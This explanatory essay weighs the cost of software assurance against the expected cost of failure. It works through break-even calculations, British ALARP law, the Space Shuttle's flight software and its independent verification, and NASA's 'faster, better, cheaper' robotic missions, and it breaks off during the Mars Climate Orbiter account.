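# When Bug-Free Software Is Worth Its Cost: Safety-Critical Systems and Ordinary Software

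## How the cost of assurance is weighed against the cost of failure

Software assurance is the work developers do, beyond writing a program, to gain justified confidence that it does what it should. It includes reviews, tests, automatic analysis of the code and, at greater expense, mathematical proof. Nearly every product gets some assurance, but how much it should get is largely an economic question, because assurance takes money and engineers' time, each further round tends to find fewer faults, and the harm from a failure varies widely between products.

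If a countdown timer reaches zero and shuts down a photo app, the user reopens it and loses a few seconds, but the same mistake in a flight computer could kill everyone on board. On 14 September 2004, a timer of this kind shut down the voice system at the air traffic control centre in Palmdale, which handles high-altitude traffic over southern California. Controllers could not speak to any aircraft, and the backup system failed within a minute. According to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), aircraft broke the minimum separation distance at least five times, and only their onboard collision-avoidance equipment prevented a crash. Engineers already knew about the bug, and the aviation authority had ordered a restart every 30 days until a patch arrived, but staff did not carry out the order.

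Software is safety-critical when its failure can kill people or destroy a very expensive system. All other software is ordinary, and its typical failure is an expense or annoyance that someone can repair afterwards. The same code can be safety-critical or ordinary, depending on the machine it controls.

### What counts as a bug, and what a proof covers

A specification states what a program is supposed to do, precisely enough to settle whether a given behaviour is acceptable. A bug is a departure from the specification. If the specification itself asks for the wrong thing, a program can follow it perfectly and still cause an accident. That is a separate kind of fault, and finding it takes different work. Pezzè and Young's textbook *Software Testing and Analysis* defines correctness as consistency with the specification in all circumstances, and adds that programs almost never achieve it unless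 the specification is trivial.

Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the specification. A routine that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion pairs a second would take nearly 600 years. Testers therefore try only a sample, and can miss bugs that other inputs would trigger. Gerard Holzmann, who wrote the widely used verification tool Spin, points out in *The Logic of Bugs* that when a program does several things at once, its outcome also depends on the order in which events happen, which testers can neither fully observe nor reproduce at will.

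Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof, rather than a sample of test inputs, to show that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Proofs differ a good deal in strength. A proof of the absence of run-time errors shows that the program never overflows a number, reads outside its own data or uses data before it has been set. A program with such a proof can still compute the wrong answer every time. A proof of functional correctness shows that the program does everything its specification says.

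Either kind of proof guarantees only the stated properties, and only under assumptions about the hardware and the tools. Holzmann gives the example of a telephone system in which a dial tone must always follow when a subscriber picks up the phone. The most direct translation into the logic that Spin uses is roughly "at every moment, if the phone comes off the hook, a dial tone eventually occurs." Because "eventually" sets no deadline, a telephone that took an hour to produce its dial tone would satisfy the formula. Holzmann therefore insists that absolute correctness does not exist. A person still has to judge whether the properties a tool checks are the right ones.

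### The expected-loss rule

The expected loss from a program is the probability of each failure multiplied by its cost, summed over all the failures under consideration. Suppose a developer can buy extra assurance at a cost of *C*. Let *L* be the cost of one failure, *p₀* the probability that one copy of the program fails in a given year without the extra assurance, and *p₁* the same probability with it. If *N* copies run for *T* years, the assurance is worth buying when

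*N* × *T* × (*p₀* − *p₁*) × *L* > *C*

The left side is the loss that the assurance prevents. If a program can fail in several ways, each way gets its own term, and the terms are added together. If failures are frequent, *p* becomes the expected number of failures per copy per year. The break-even point is the reduction at which the two sides are equal.

If a hypothetical 10,000-line program costs $40 a line to develop ordinarily and $1,000 a line with high assurance, the assurance adds $9.6 million to a $400,000 project. If there is one copy, and its failure would destroy equipment worth $300 million, the extra spending breaks even when it cuts the chance of failure by 9.6/300, or 3.2 percentage points. Cutting the chance from 5 percent to 1 percent would be worthwhile. But if the ordinary version already has less than a 3.2 percent chance of failing, even a proof that removed all the risk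 would not recover its cost at this price. If each failure instead costs $50,000, perhaps from a few hours of lost orders at an online shop, the assurance has to prevent 192 failures to break even.

The comparison depends heavily on the 25-to-1 cost ratio, which may be far too high for assurance that stops short of proof. Ganssle's *The Cost of Quality* (2012) summarises a paper by O. Benediktsson on IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard with four assurance levels. The level depends on how bad a failure would be and determines how much assurance work the developer must do. At the third level, where a failure could kill one person, Benediktsson put the effort at about 1.7 times that for a normal product, and calculated that an organisation with a very mature development process could recover the whole difference. These figures come from a cost-estimating model, so they are weaker evidence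 than records of actual spending. If they are roughly right, the extra cost of the 10,000-line program falls to about $280,000.

| Cost of one failure | Break-even if assurance adds $9.6 million | Break-even if it adds $280,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 3.2 percentage points off the chance of failure | 0.09 percentage points |
| $50,000 | 192 failures prevented | 6 failures prevented |
| $2 | 4.8 million failures prevented | 140,000 failures prevented |

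The last row is the photo app, with $2 standing for a few minutes of someone's time. An app with a million users could reach even 4.8 million failures in five years if each user met about one failure a year. But the users lose the $2 and the developer pays for the assurance, so assurance looks much less worthwhile to the developer than to society. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives this as one reason formal verification has stayed rare. He gives as the larger reason that, with proofs written by hand, the expected cost of the bugs in most systems is lower than the cost of eliminating them.

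### The next dollar

The rule applies to each further step of assurance separately, because a package can pass as a whole even if one of its steps costs more than the loss it prevents. Suppose the $9.6 million package lowers the chance of the $300 million failure from 5 percent to 1 percent. It prevents $12 million of expected loss, so it passes. But suppose the first $2 million goes on extra reviews and automatic analysis and lowers the chance to 2 percent, and the other $7.6 million goes on proof and lowers it to 1 percent. The first step prevents $9 million of expected loss, and the second prevents $3 million. A developer who looks only at the package buys both steps and spends $4.6 million more on proof than the expected loss it prevents.

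National totals for the cost of bugs are a poor guide for the same reason. The best-known comes from a 2002 study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which estimated that software defects cost the American economy $59.5 billion a year. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the ESBMC verification tool, the study estimated that better testing and verification could feasibly remove $22.2 billion of this, leaving well over half the loss in place. Neither figure helps a developer decide whether to do another round of review on a particular product.

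The next dollar also has rivals. *Why Verify Software?*, an essay by a verification researcher, takes aim at the field's habit of showing audiences pictures of exploding rockets. To claim that verification makes software safer, the essay argues, a researcher would have to establish four things:

- that the flaws it reveals are of a kind that could compromise safety;
- that ordinary testing would not have found them before release, since otherwise they are "merely expensive, not harmful";
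- that a dollar spent on verification adds more safety than the same dollar spent on other improvements to the software;
- that success does not have side effects, such as managers speeding up the schedule because they now feel safe.

The essay still supports verification, but as a way to reduce overall cost, including the cost of accidents. If the aim were only to minimise damage from bugs, the best method would be to strip the software down or do without it. *What Use is Verified Software?* (Rushby, 2007) starts from a similar premise, that the world wants trustworthy and cost-effective systems and cares little whether anyone has verified their software.

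### Holzmann's question

In *Economics of Software Verification* (2001), Holzmann asked the verification community how to determine the value formal verification adds over conventional testing, which is more readily available. He also asked whether it is possible to show objectively when the potential benefits of verification will outweigh its added costs. The baseline is therefore the testing developers would do anyway. If that testing would have caught a bug, finding it through formal verification adds only the savings from a somewhat cheaper repair.

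Holzmann's *Software Analysis and Model Checking*, from the following year, reports that industrial software normally reaches customers with between 0.5 and 5 defects per thousand lines. That range comes from counting customer complaints, and Holzmann suspects that the true number of latent defects is at least ten times higher. At the reported rate, the 10,000-line program would ship with between 5 and 50 bugs that customers notice. If the extra $9.6 million removed all of them, it would cost between $192,000 and $1.92 million per bug. That would be worth paying to prevent the loss of a spacecraft, but not to fix a misaligned menu.

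In an eighteen-month project on the call-processing software of a commercial telephone switch, Holzmann's team used model checking, in which a computer searches the possible states of a simplified model of the program. The method found roughly ten times as many defects as traditional testing. Holzmann argued that there are so many latent defects that almost any technique that differs enough from testing should catch enough extra ones to justify its use.

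That last step moves from a count of defects to a judgement about money, and the move is shakier than it looks. Wagner (2006), in *A Literature Survey of the Software Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, wrote out what it requires. The saving from applying a technique is the sum, over every fault *i* in the program, of

*πᵢ* × (1 − *θᵢ*) × (*vᵢ* + *fᵢ*)

where *πᵢ* is the probability that the fault leads to a failure in the field, *θᵢ* the probability that the technique misses it, *vᵢ* the cost of repairing it after release and *fᵢ* the cost of the damage. Against this stand the costs of setting the technique up, running it and fixing what it finds. When developers apply several techniques in turn, each one gets credit only for the faults that the earlier ones missed, which is Holzmann's "added value" in symbols.

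Wagner then looked for typical values in published studies. Repair costs were easier to estimate. A defect takes about 27 staff-hours to remove once the product is in the field, against about 8 during system testing and about 1 during a review of the requirements. The damage *f* and the probability *π* were the hardest to estimate. Companies rarely publish their losses, and it is often impossible to trace a loss to a single fault. The limited evidence on *π* suggested that it falls geometrically from one fault to the next, so that a few faults cause most of the failures. A technique can also find most defects but miss the most severe ones. In one comparison, three tools for finding bugs in Java programs caught 81 percent of the known defects but only 22 percent of the most severe. Finding ten times as many defects may therefore be worth far more than ten times the money, or very little, depending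 on which defects they are.

Verification practitioners seem to reason with a rough version of the formula. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 practitioners and analysed 29 of the interviews. Asked when verification is useful, 22 of the 29 named how critical the software is (*L* in the rule above) and 8 named how many people use it (*N*). Eleven said it works only where the requirements are well defined, and four wanted code that changes little, since every change can break the proof. Ten named cost against benefit as a barrier, and one of them called verification "ridiculously expensive". Most of the interviewees were researchers and more than half developed the tools they used, so any bias in the sample probably favours verification, which makes the complaints about cost more believable.

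### When a failure can kill

Applying the rule requires a money figure for *L*, and some failures kill people. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. This is the current American figure, set by the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) for analyses with 2025 as the base year, effective from March 2026. The method dates from the department's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (2013), which set the figure at $9.1 million. The department has since raised it to reflect changes in prices and real incomes.

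If a life is valued at $14.2 million, the extra $9.6 million of assurance breaks even by preventing about two-thirds of one expected death. An accident that killed 150 people would be a loss of $2.13 billion, excluding the aircraft, and the break-even point would drop from 3.2 percentage points to 0.45.

British law gives safety still more weight. Employers must reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". In the leading case on that phrase, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. It held that an owner may refuse a safety measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the sacrifice and the risk. The workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains in *ALARP "at a glance"* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours a measure if its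 benefits exceed its costs, whereas the British rule requires it unless the costs grossly exceed the benefits. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly would not.

HSE has no formula for when a cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It has only rules of thumb, which its nuclear inspectors took from a 1987 inquiry into a power station. Under these, companies may have to spend up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, with a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year over a life of 25 years. At 2003 values for deaths and injuries, the expected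 loss over those 25 years is £9,283. With a factor of ten, the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000 to remove the risk. That is a small sum for an accident of that size, and it depends on the 1-in-100,000 estimate. HSE warns that estimates of how often rare accidents happen are uncertain, so it expects companies to vary their inputs and check whether the conclusion changes.

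A factor of ten cuts the break-even point for the 10,000-line program to a tenth. If the $300 million stood for about 21 deaths, the British rule would require a developer to buy the assurance even if it reduced the chance of failure by only 0.32 percentage points. In HSE's guidance, the comparison starts from the present situation, so it looks at what the next measure would add. The developer's ability to pay does not count.

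Some requirements also apply whatever the balance of costs and benefits. Under HSE's checklist, a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk, override a statutory duty or excuse a company from established good practice. Fixed safety targets are also binding. Aviation regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a catastrophic failure on an airliner, and a manufacturer that misses this target cannot be excused because the last reduction in risk was too expensive. Sometimes the rules fix the method as well. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, by King, Hammond and colleagues, describes a safety-critical project under British defence standards that required formal methods. The team wrote about 150 proofs for its specification and discharged some 9,000 further proof obligations from the code. The paper examines whether proof was worth its cost, but the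 team had to use formal methods either way.

Under such rules, someone still weighs cost against risk, but earlier and for a whole class of products at once. HSE says a company that follows good practice need not work through the costs and remaining risk itself, because the people who established the practice have already done so.

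## The Space Shuttle's flight software

The Space Shuttle was a reusable spacecraft that NASA, the American space agency, flew with crews on 135 missions between 1981 and 2011. When its designers began work in the early 1970s, few aircraft or spacecraft relied on a digital computer to turn the pilot's commands into movements of the engines and control surfaces. With no established good practice to follow, NASA and its contractors had to work out how to write software that every crew's lives would depend on, and how much to spend on it.

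### What the software controlled

According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), the Shuttle was unstable and could not fly during ascent or descent without active control from a pilot or an automatic system. The pilot's commands also went through the onboard computers, so if the software had failed completely in either phase, nobody could have steered. In SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross* (2012), a manager of the Shuttle's backup software estimates that 120 milliseconds without control could be enough to lose the vehicle.

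The computers took over the countdown 31 seconds before launch. They lit the three main engines, checked that the engines were running properly and only then ignited the solid rocket boosters, which could not be shut down once lit. During ascent the software swivelled and throttled the engines, released the boosters and steered the Shuttle into orbit. During the return it moved the control surfaces and fired small jets to keep the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew, on course for a runway.

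Four identical computers ran copies of this primary software. They compared their inputs and outputs every 3 to 4 milliseconds, according to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), and the operating system immediately dropped any computer that had failed. This protected the crew from a broken computer but not from a bug, because all four copies would make the same mistake at the same time. NASA therefore had a different company, Rockwell, write a separate backup program for a fifth computer. The backup had about 90,000 lines of code, enough to complete an ascent or landing safely and hold the vehicle steady in orbit. As of 1996, no crew had needed it in flight.

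The backup software also added another way for the system to fail. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the planned launch of the first mission, astronauts and technicians tried to start the backup and could not. NASA's Jack Garman explained in an article excerpted by the NASA Office of Logic Design that the backup had no way to initialise itself properly alongside the primary software. The Shuttle flew two days later.

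### From specification to flight

In *They Write the Right Stuff*, the journalist Fishman (1996) profiled the 260 people who wrote the shuttle's primary software in an office building across the street from the Johnson Space Center, near Houston. The group belonged to IBM until 1994 and to Lockheed Martin by the time of the article.

About a third of the group's work came before anyone wrote code. NASA and the group agreed in writing on exactly what each change should do, and no programmer could change a line without a specification for it. One upgrade, which let the Shuttle navigate by GPS, involved 6,366 lines and had a 2,500-page specification. The specification for the whole program was 40,000 pages long, or about one page for every ten lines of code.

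NASA and its contractors changed the software's requirements more than 2,000 times between 1975 and the first flight, according to *Learning from the Past to Face the Risks of Today* (*Communications of the ACM*) by Nancy Leveson, the computer scientist who chaired the committee behind the 1993 assessment. A NASA control board ranked the proposed changes, and only those it approved went forward.

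One team then wrote the code and another team, under a different boss, tried to find flaws in it. The developers began holding formal inspections, in which colleagues read the code together under a moderator, partly because they hoped to leave the verifiers nothing to find. Fishman reports that the group caught 85 percent of its errors before formal testing began and 99.9 percent before it delivered the program to NASA. The software usually flew six to nine months after delivery. In that time, NASA tested it on real flight hardware and crews trained with it in simulators.

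The group also kept two large databases. One recorded every change to every line of code, with its date and the reason for it. The other recorded every error from almost 20 years of work, including who found it, what had introduced it and why each earlier check had missed it. The group used these records to build statistical models that predicted how many errors a new version would contain. If the coders and testers found fewer than predicted, they kept looking.

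When the group found an error, it removed the error, traced its cause, changed the step in the development process that should have caught it, and searched the rest of the program for similar errors. In one version that the group had delivered for crew training, for example, a rounding mistake made the Shuttle's robot arm stop moving as its wrist neared a full turn. The group found eight places in the code with the same pattern. Seven were harmless, but the eighth was in the routine that pointed the main antenna, where it could have cut off communication with the ground at a critical moment.

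*Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015), written by an engineer who had worked on the software since before the first flight, describes a more alarming case. In September 1981 the crew of the second mission was in the simulator, practising an emergency landing in Spain after losing all three engines, when all four primary computers froze. Two of the simulated engine failures had come about a second apart. A routine that needed several passes to finish had restarted halfway through without resetting itself, and it sent the program to an arbitrary place in the code. The backup took over successfully, but the same error had been in the software on the first flight.

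The group responded by auditing all the multi-pass code. But in March 1986 a code review found another error of the same kind, which had flown on more than 20 missions. Orr writes that the audit should have caught it. Apparently someone had looked at the variable and explained the problem away, because the requirements for that kind of emergency were confusing.

None of these steps proved that the code was correct. Testing could not prove it either, because showing that software fails less than once in ten million hours would take far longer than the software's working life. The group instead reasoned that if a stable, well-measured process had produced very few faults so far, the next version should have very few too. This inference is reasonable but much weaker than a guarantee.

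### How many errors were left

Fishman's figures made the software famous. The last three versions, each 420,000 lines long, had one error each, and the last 11 versions had 17 errors in total. He estimated that commercial programs of the same complexity would have had 5,000. That is about 12 errors per thousand lines, which is above the range Holzmann reported from customer complaints but within his guess at the true number.

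Fishman also called the software bug-free. Leveson calls such claims a myth, and the record supports her. Fishman's count could include only errors that someone had already found. According to Orr, when Challenger broke apart in January 1986, the primary software still contained more than 300 errors that people would find over the next 25 years.

The National Research Council's committee counted 16 potentially fatal errors in versions released between 1981 and the early 1990s. Eight were in code that flew, but none was triggered in flight. Orr later counted 17, and none of those was triggered in flight either. The committee also counted 12 less serious errors that did occur in flight. Three threatened the mission, and crews or ground controllers worked around the other nine.

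The fatal errors stayed hidden mainly because only rare emergencies would trigger them. One would have mattered only if a main engine had failed within 40 milliseconds of liftoff, which Orr puts at roughly 1 in 100,000. A far more dangerous error could mistime the commands for separating the boosters and the fuel tank, as a hardware test confirmed in August 1984. Orr puts the odds of this mistiming at 1 in 6. NASA halted the preparations hours before launch and delayed the flight two days to fix the program. This is the pattern Wagner described, in which a few faults account for most of the risk.

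NASA did not fix every software error it knew about. On one mission in 1992, the primary software flew with 50 waivers, or formal decisions to accept a known problem. Three of them covered errors that could in principle have destroyed the vehicle, but only in situations that procedures or physical limits ruled out.

The quality of the work also depended on morale. Leveson writes that engineers usually traced errors to brief lapses in the process or to periods of low morale. Orr (2010), in *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy*, names 1993 to 1998 as the worst years for morale and staff turnover, as aerospace companies merged. Fishman's admiring account dates from the middle of that period.

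### What it cost

NASA's early estimate for developing the software was $20 million, but it spent about $200 million. Keeping the software up to date cost much more than that over the years. Fishman puts the cost at $35 million a year, while the National Research Council's committee puts it at approximately $100 million.

Fishman's figure is the budget of the 260 people who wrote the primary software, while the committee's covers the complete development and assurance process. The committee's figure includes about $60 million for the flight software contractors, among them the company that wrote the backup, and about $24 million for the laboratory that tested the software with the Shuttle's electronics. The rest paid for work such as adapting the software to each mission and writing the software for the main engines. The figures are also a few years apart, but the difference in scope accounts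 for most of the gap.

The widely repeated cost per line comes from the smaller figure, $35 million a year. Over twenty years that is $700 million, or $1,667 for each of the 420,000 lines. C2 Wiki's *They Write The Right Stuff*, a page on a discussion site for programmers, gives $1,600. The computer scientist Gabriel, in *Lessons From The Science of Nothing At All*, rounds it to $1,700 and adds that each line got about 25 hours of someone's attention.

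This estimate is rough, and it depends largely on which lines are counted. It assumes the same budget every year and includes only the code that flew. The group also maintained about 1.4 million lines of supporting software for building, testing and simulating the flight code, and had to keep it to the same standard, because a faulty test program can hide a faulty flight program. Spread over all 1.8 million lines, the cost is less than $400 a line. But most of the group's spending was on changes. NASA's figures show about 152,000 lines changed between 1983 and 1991, or 17,000 a year, which at $35 million a year is roughly $2,000 for each line changed.

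Gabriel thinks the money was well spent because deaths in the space programme are unacceptable. But Peter Norvig, a computer scientist who once led a research division at NASA, has argued that the agency overpaid.

### The break-even point

The expected-loss rule can test these opinions. At seven flights a year, roughly the pace of the mid-1990s, $100 million a year comes to about $14 million a flight. Fishman values an orbiter at $4 billion. The spending therefore breaks even if it cuts the chance of losing the orbiter by 0.36 percentage points per flight, or saves one orbiter every 280 flights.

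Seven astronauts, valued at the current American figure of $14.2 million each, add about $100 million to the loss and lower the break-even point only from 0.36 to 0.35. The orbiter's value matters far more. If it were $2 billion, the break-even point would double. An accident also has other costs. After Challenger, the fleet did not fly for more than two and a half years.

| Yearly spending | Cost per flight | Break-even cut in the chance of losing a $4 billion orbiter |
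|---|---|---|
| $100 million (the whole process) | $14.3 million | 0.36 percentage points, or 1 flight in 280 |
| $35 million (the group that wrote the primary software) | $5 million | 0.125 percentage points, or 1 in 800 |
| $3.2 million (an independent check of the software) | $0.46 million | 0.011 percentage points, or 1 in 8,750 |

The top row overstates the cost of the extra assurance, because NASA would still have had to pay people to write an ordinary version, add functions almost every year and adapt it to each mission. If NASA would have spent half of the $100 million on that work anyway, the break-even point falls to 0.18 percentage points.

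Nobody ever flew an orbiter with ordinary software, so it is hard to know how often such software would have destroyed one. Orr reports that the group and the test laboratories found 2,764 errors before the first flight. About 1 in 50 of the errors found later in the ascent and landing software was potentially fatal, so Orr estimates that around 55 of the 2,764 were too. At the same rate, Fishman's 5,000 errors would include about 100 potentially fatal ones. This does not give a probability of disaster, because most of the 100 would need some other failure to trigger them.

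NASA's own risk assessments put the chance of a catastrophic software error during ascent at 1 in 600 for the first flight and 1 in 4,400 by the end of the programme. Given that final figure, the whole $100 million was worth spending if ordinary software would have destroyed an orbiter more often than about once in 260 flights. That seems likely, because the estimated risk on the first flight was 1 in 600 even after years of software testing. That estimate also gave credit for ejection seats that might have saved the crew, so the chance of losing the vehicle was higher. The spending probably paid for itself, but this conclusion rests on a probability that nobody measured.

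The Shuttle's actual record was much worse than 1 in 600. NASA lost two orbiters in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and fourteen astronauts died. Neither loss had anything to do with software. Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of Challenger's boosters, and a piece of insulating foam damaged Columbia's wing.

NASA estimated that software accounted for about 2 percent of the total risk on the first flight and about 2 percent near the end of the program. Perfect software would therefore have left about 98 percent of the risk in place, and by the 1990s NASA would probably have saved more lives by spending any extra money on the boosters or the heat shield. This does not show that NASA could safely have spent less on software, because the software's share of the risk was small partly thanks to the money already spent on it.

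The Shuttle's 135 flights are too few to establish how safe its software was. If the software had a 0.36 percent chance of causing a disaster on each flight, there would still have been about a 62 percent chance that it caused none in 135 flights.

### The dispute over independent verification

In 1992 NASA had to consider whether additional spending on checking the Shuttle's software was worthwhile. After the Challenger accident, several investigations had looked at how NASA checked the software, although it had not caused the accident. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission, warned against managers' suggestions that NASA could cut back on expensive tests so late in the programme. A later committee objected that IBM was both writing and verifying the software. In 1988 NASA hired another company, Intermetrics, to check the work independently. Intermetrics began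 with 40 people on the job and had 24 by 1992, at a cost of $3.2 million a year.

The Shuttle programme office planned to end this work by October 1992. It argued that the software and the process behind it were mature, that the reduction in risk did not justify the cost, and that the money would be better spent elsewhere. NASA asked the National Research Council for its opinion, and the Council set up the committee that Leveson chaired.

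The office's question was sensible, but the threshold for keeping the checkers was very low. As the table shows, spending $3.2 million a year on them pays for itself if they prevent the loss of one orbiter in 8,750 flights. If the final risk of 1 in 4,400 is right, the checkers met that threshold if the risk without them would have been at least about 1 in 2,900.

The committee had evidence that the checkers were finding serious errors. Intermetrics had reported four potentially fatal problems in the way the primary and backup software worked together. One could have shut down all the main engines. The other three could have caused the loss of the orbiter and its crew if the backup had been needed while the crew was abandoning an ascent. These situations were unlikely, but they were the ones in which a crew would have depended most on the software. The committee found that the contractors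 gave little attention to such abnormal conditions in their own inspections.

In May 1992, while the committee was at work, the crew of the orbiter Endeavour was trying to reach a stranded communications satellite when the routine that calculated the engine firings for the approach failed to produce an answer. The routine stored the Shuttle's position and speed in high precision but compared them with limits stored in low precision, and the mismatch kept it from reaching a solution. Ground controllers saved the mission by sending up a suitable value.

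IBM could fairly reply that it had coded the routine correctly, because NASA's requirements asked for exactly this mixture. The error was in the specification rather than the code, so a process built around checking code against its specification could easily miss it.

Intermetrics had earlier built a tool that found more than 3,400 places where the primary software mixed the two kinds of number. To save money, the programme office then limited the detailed analysis to functions it classed as safety-critical, which excluded the rendezvous routine. The committee thought that Intermetrics "may well have discovered" the error if it had been free to continue.

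In its interim report of July 1992, the committee concluded that the software process was inadequate without the independent check and that ending the check would harm safety. IBM, Rockwell and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected that the evidence did not support this conclusion about their parts of the work. The committee replied that it had judged the process as a whole and kept the statement. It relied on NASA's safety requirements for crewed vehicles and did not estimate how much risk the checkers removed. The break-even figure gives the conclusion more support than the committee claimed for it.

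NASA relented and made the independent check a permanent part of the programme, but it did not adopt the committee's other main recommendation on the subject, to place responsibility for the check outside the Shuttle programme. When the committee published its final report in 1993, the checkers still got their budget and instructions from the programme office that had tried to end their work. In *Independent Verification and Validation of Software* (2003), NASA's inspector general called independent verification a critical control against catastrophic software failures, and found that NASA had not made sure that all the projects that might need it had been assessed.

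## Robotic spacecraft and the Ariane 5 rocket

The loss of a robotic spacecraft kills nobody. A space agency loses the vehicle, the launch and several years of scientific work, and it can put a rough price on all of them. NASA could therefore consider accepting more failures on its robotic missions so that it could afford more flights, a policy it could never have proposed for the Shuttle.

### Goldin's argument

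Daniel Goldin became NASA's administrator in 1992. Until then, according to Nextgov (2000), NASA had launched about two planetary missions a decade, at $1 billion or more each. Goldin wanted to launch one every year for much less, under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper". In a 2000 speech at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's planetary missions, he said the plan had allowed for two or three setbacks in every ten missions.

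Norvig, the former NASA computer scientist, retold the argument in Seibel's *Coders at Work*, a book of interviews with programmers. If NASA flew more and cheaper missions, some would fail, but it would still get more done for the same money. He called this undeniably true but politically unacceptable. The public notices when NASA loses a spacecraft, but not whether it cost $100 million or $1 billion.

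Norvig had similar doubts about software. Seibel asked him about the $1,500 a line that people quoted for spacecraft software, a figure close to the Shuttle's. Cook, in *Maybe NASA could use some buggy software*, quotes Norvig's reply: "I think they might be better off with buggy software." Norvig gave an example from crewed flight. When one electrical part fails, a hundred messages may scroll past the astronauts, and NASA trains them to recognise the single cause. Software could identify the cause for them, but NASA prefers not to risk trouble with more software. The high standard therefore keeps people from writing some useful programs, a loss that is easy to overlook.

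Cook thinks Norvig's remark makes more sense for missions without a crew. For example, if raising the chance of success from 98 to 99 percent doubles the price of a mission, Cook thinks NASA should fly two missions at 98 percent instead.

The case is just as clear at lower success rates. With $1 billion, NASA could fly ten missions at $100 million each, with a 75 percent chance of success, or five at $200 million each, with a 95 percent chance. On average, the ten cheap missions would yield 7.5 successes and the five expensive ones 4.75. Even if the expensive missions never failed, they would yield only five successes. Doubling the price is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the chance of success, which is impossible once that chance is 50 percent or higher.

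The same figures show why the policy is hard to defend in public. If failures are independent, an administrator who chooses the ten cheap missions has a 94 percent chance of losing at least one, compared with 23 percent for the five expensive missions.

### Why this does not settle the software question

This calculation compares whole missions, but software is only part of a mission's price. If software takes $10 million of the $100 million, doubling its budget raises the price by 10 percent, to $110 million. Each $1 billion then buys about 9.1 missions instead of ten, averaged over a long programme. The extra spending is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percent in relative terms, from 75 percent to above 82.5 percent.

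| How NASA spends $1 billion | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 missions at $100 million | 75% | 7.5 |
| 5 missions at $200 million | 95% | 4.75 |
| 9.1 missions at $110 million, with twice the software budget | 80% | 7.3 |
| The same | 85% | 7.7 |
| The same | 90% | 8.2 |

The expected-loss rule gives the same answer when *L* is the cost of replacing a success. If a mission costs $100 million and three in four succeed, NASA pays an average of $133 million per success. Spending an extra $10 million on a mission therefore breaks even if it raises the chance of success by 7.5 percentage points.

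Whether doubling the software budget can achieve this depends on how many failures software causes. Raising the success rate from 75 to 82.5 percent means preventing 30 percent of all failures, so if software causes less than 30 percent of them, even perfect software would not recover the money. If missions already succeed more than 91 percent of the time, a 10 percent price increase can never pay for itself, because the success rate would have to exceed 100 percent.

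Better software can also prevent some failures that begin in the hardware. In an article from NASA (2013), an engineer reviewed eight deep-space missions and concluded that software had become "the last refuge" for fixing problems that came up during development. While testing the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, for example, engineers found a fault in a chip that could have fed the spacecraft outdated readings from its sun sensors and caused it to lose power. If software can work around faults like this, the 30 percent is easier to reach.

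### The record of "faster, better, cheaper"

NASA launched 16 missions under Goldin's slogan between 1992 and 1999. Ward (2010), in *Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited*, counts ten successes and six failures. Nine of the first ten succeeded, including Mars Pathfinder, which put a rover on Mars for a fifteenth of the cost of the Viking mission 20 years earlier. Another, the asteroid probe NEAR, cost $122 million instead of the $200 million first estimated, and ended its mission by landing on an asteroid, though it was not designed to land. But in 1999, four out of five missions failed.

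Ward, a US Air Force officer who worked on buying military equipment, defends the programme by arguing that success per dollar matters more than success per attempt. All 16 missions together cost less than Cassini, a single large mission to Saturn. The portfolio calculation supports Ward, because even at the actual success rate of 62.5 percent, ten cheap missions would average 6.25 successes, compared with 4.75 for five expensive ones.

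However, counting successes treats them all as equal, and Cassini was much more capable than any of the 16 spacecraft. Ward replies that a mission with half the capability is better if it costs a tenth as much. Ward also assumes that only time and money limit the number of attempts, which is not quite true for Mars. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *In the wake of Mars failures, should NASA still pursue faster, better, cheaper?* points out that good launch opportunities come only about every 26 months. If NASA can fly only one or two missions at each opportunity, success per attempt matters again.

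Goldin preferred a different count, saying in the speech at JPL that NASA had launched 146 payloads worth $18 billion since 1992 and lost about $500 million worth, or less than 3 percent. This figure covers all of NASA's payloads and weights them by price, so a few expensive successes outweigh many cheap failures. It is a poor measure of how reliable the cheap missions were.

Six failures in 16 missions were not far above what Goldin had allowed for. If each mission had a 25 percent chance of failing, six or more would fail about one time in five. The cluster in 1999 is harder to attribute to luck, because at the same rate the chance of at least four failures in five missions is under 2 percent. That figure makes the cluster look more surprising than it was, since 1999 was picked out afterwards as the worst year. Ward suggests that people may have become tired or overconfident, or that NASA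 had pushed too far after its early successes.

### The two Mars losses of 1999

Mars Climate Orbiter reached Mars on 23 September 1999 about 170 kilometres too close to the surface, according to NASA (2009), and the atmosphere probably destroyed it. On the way, the spacecraft had often fired small thrusters to keep itself aligned, and each firing changed its course slightly. A program on the ground calculated these pushes in pound-seconds, but the navigation software treated them as newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45. The specification required metric units, so this was a bug in the strict sense.

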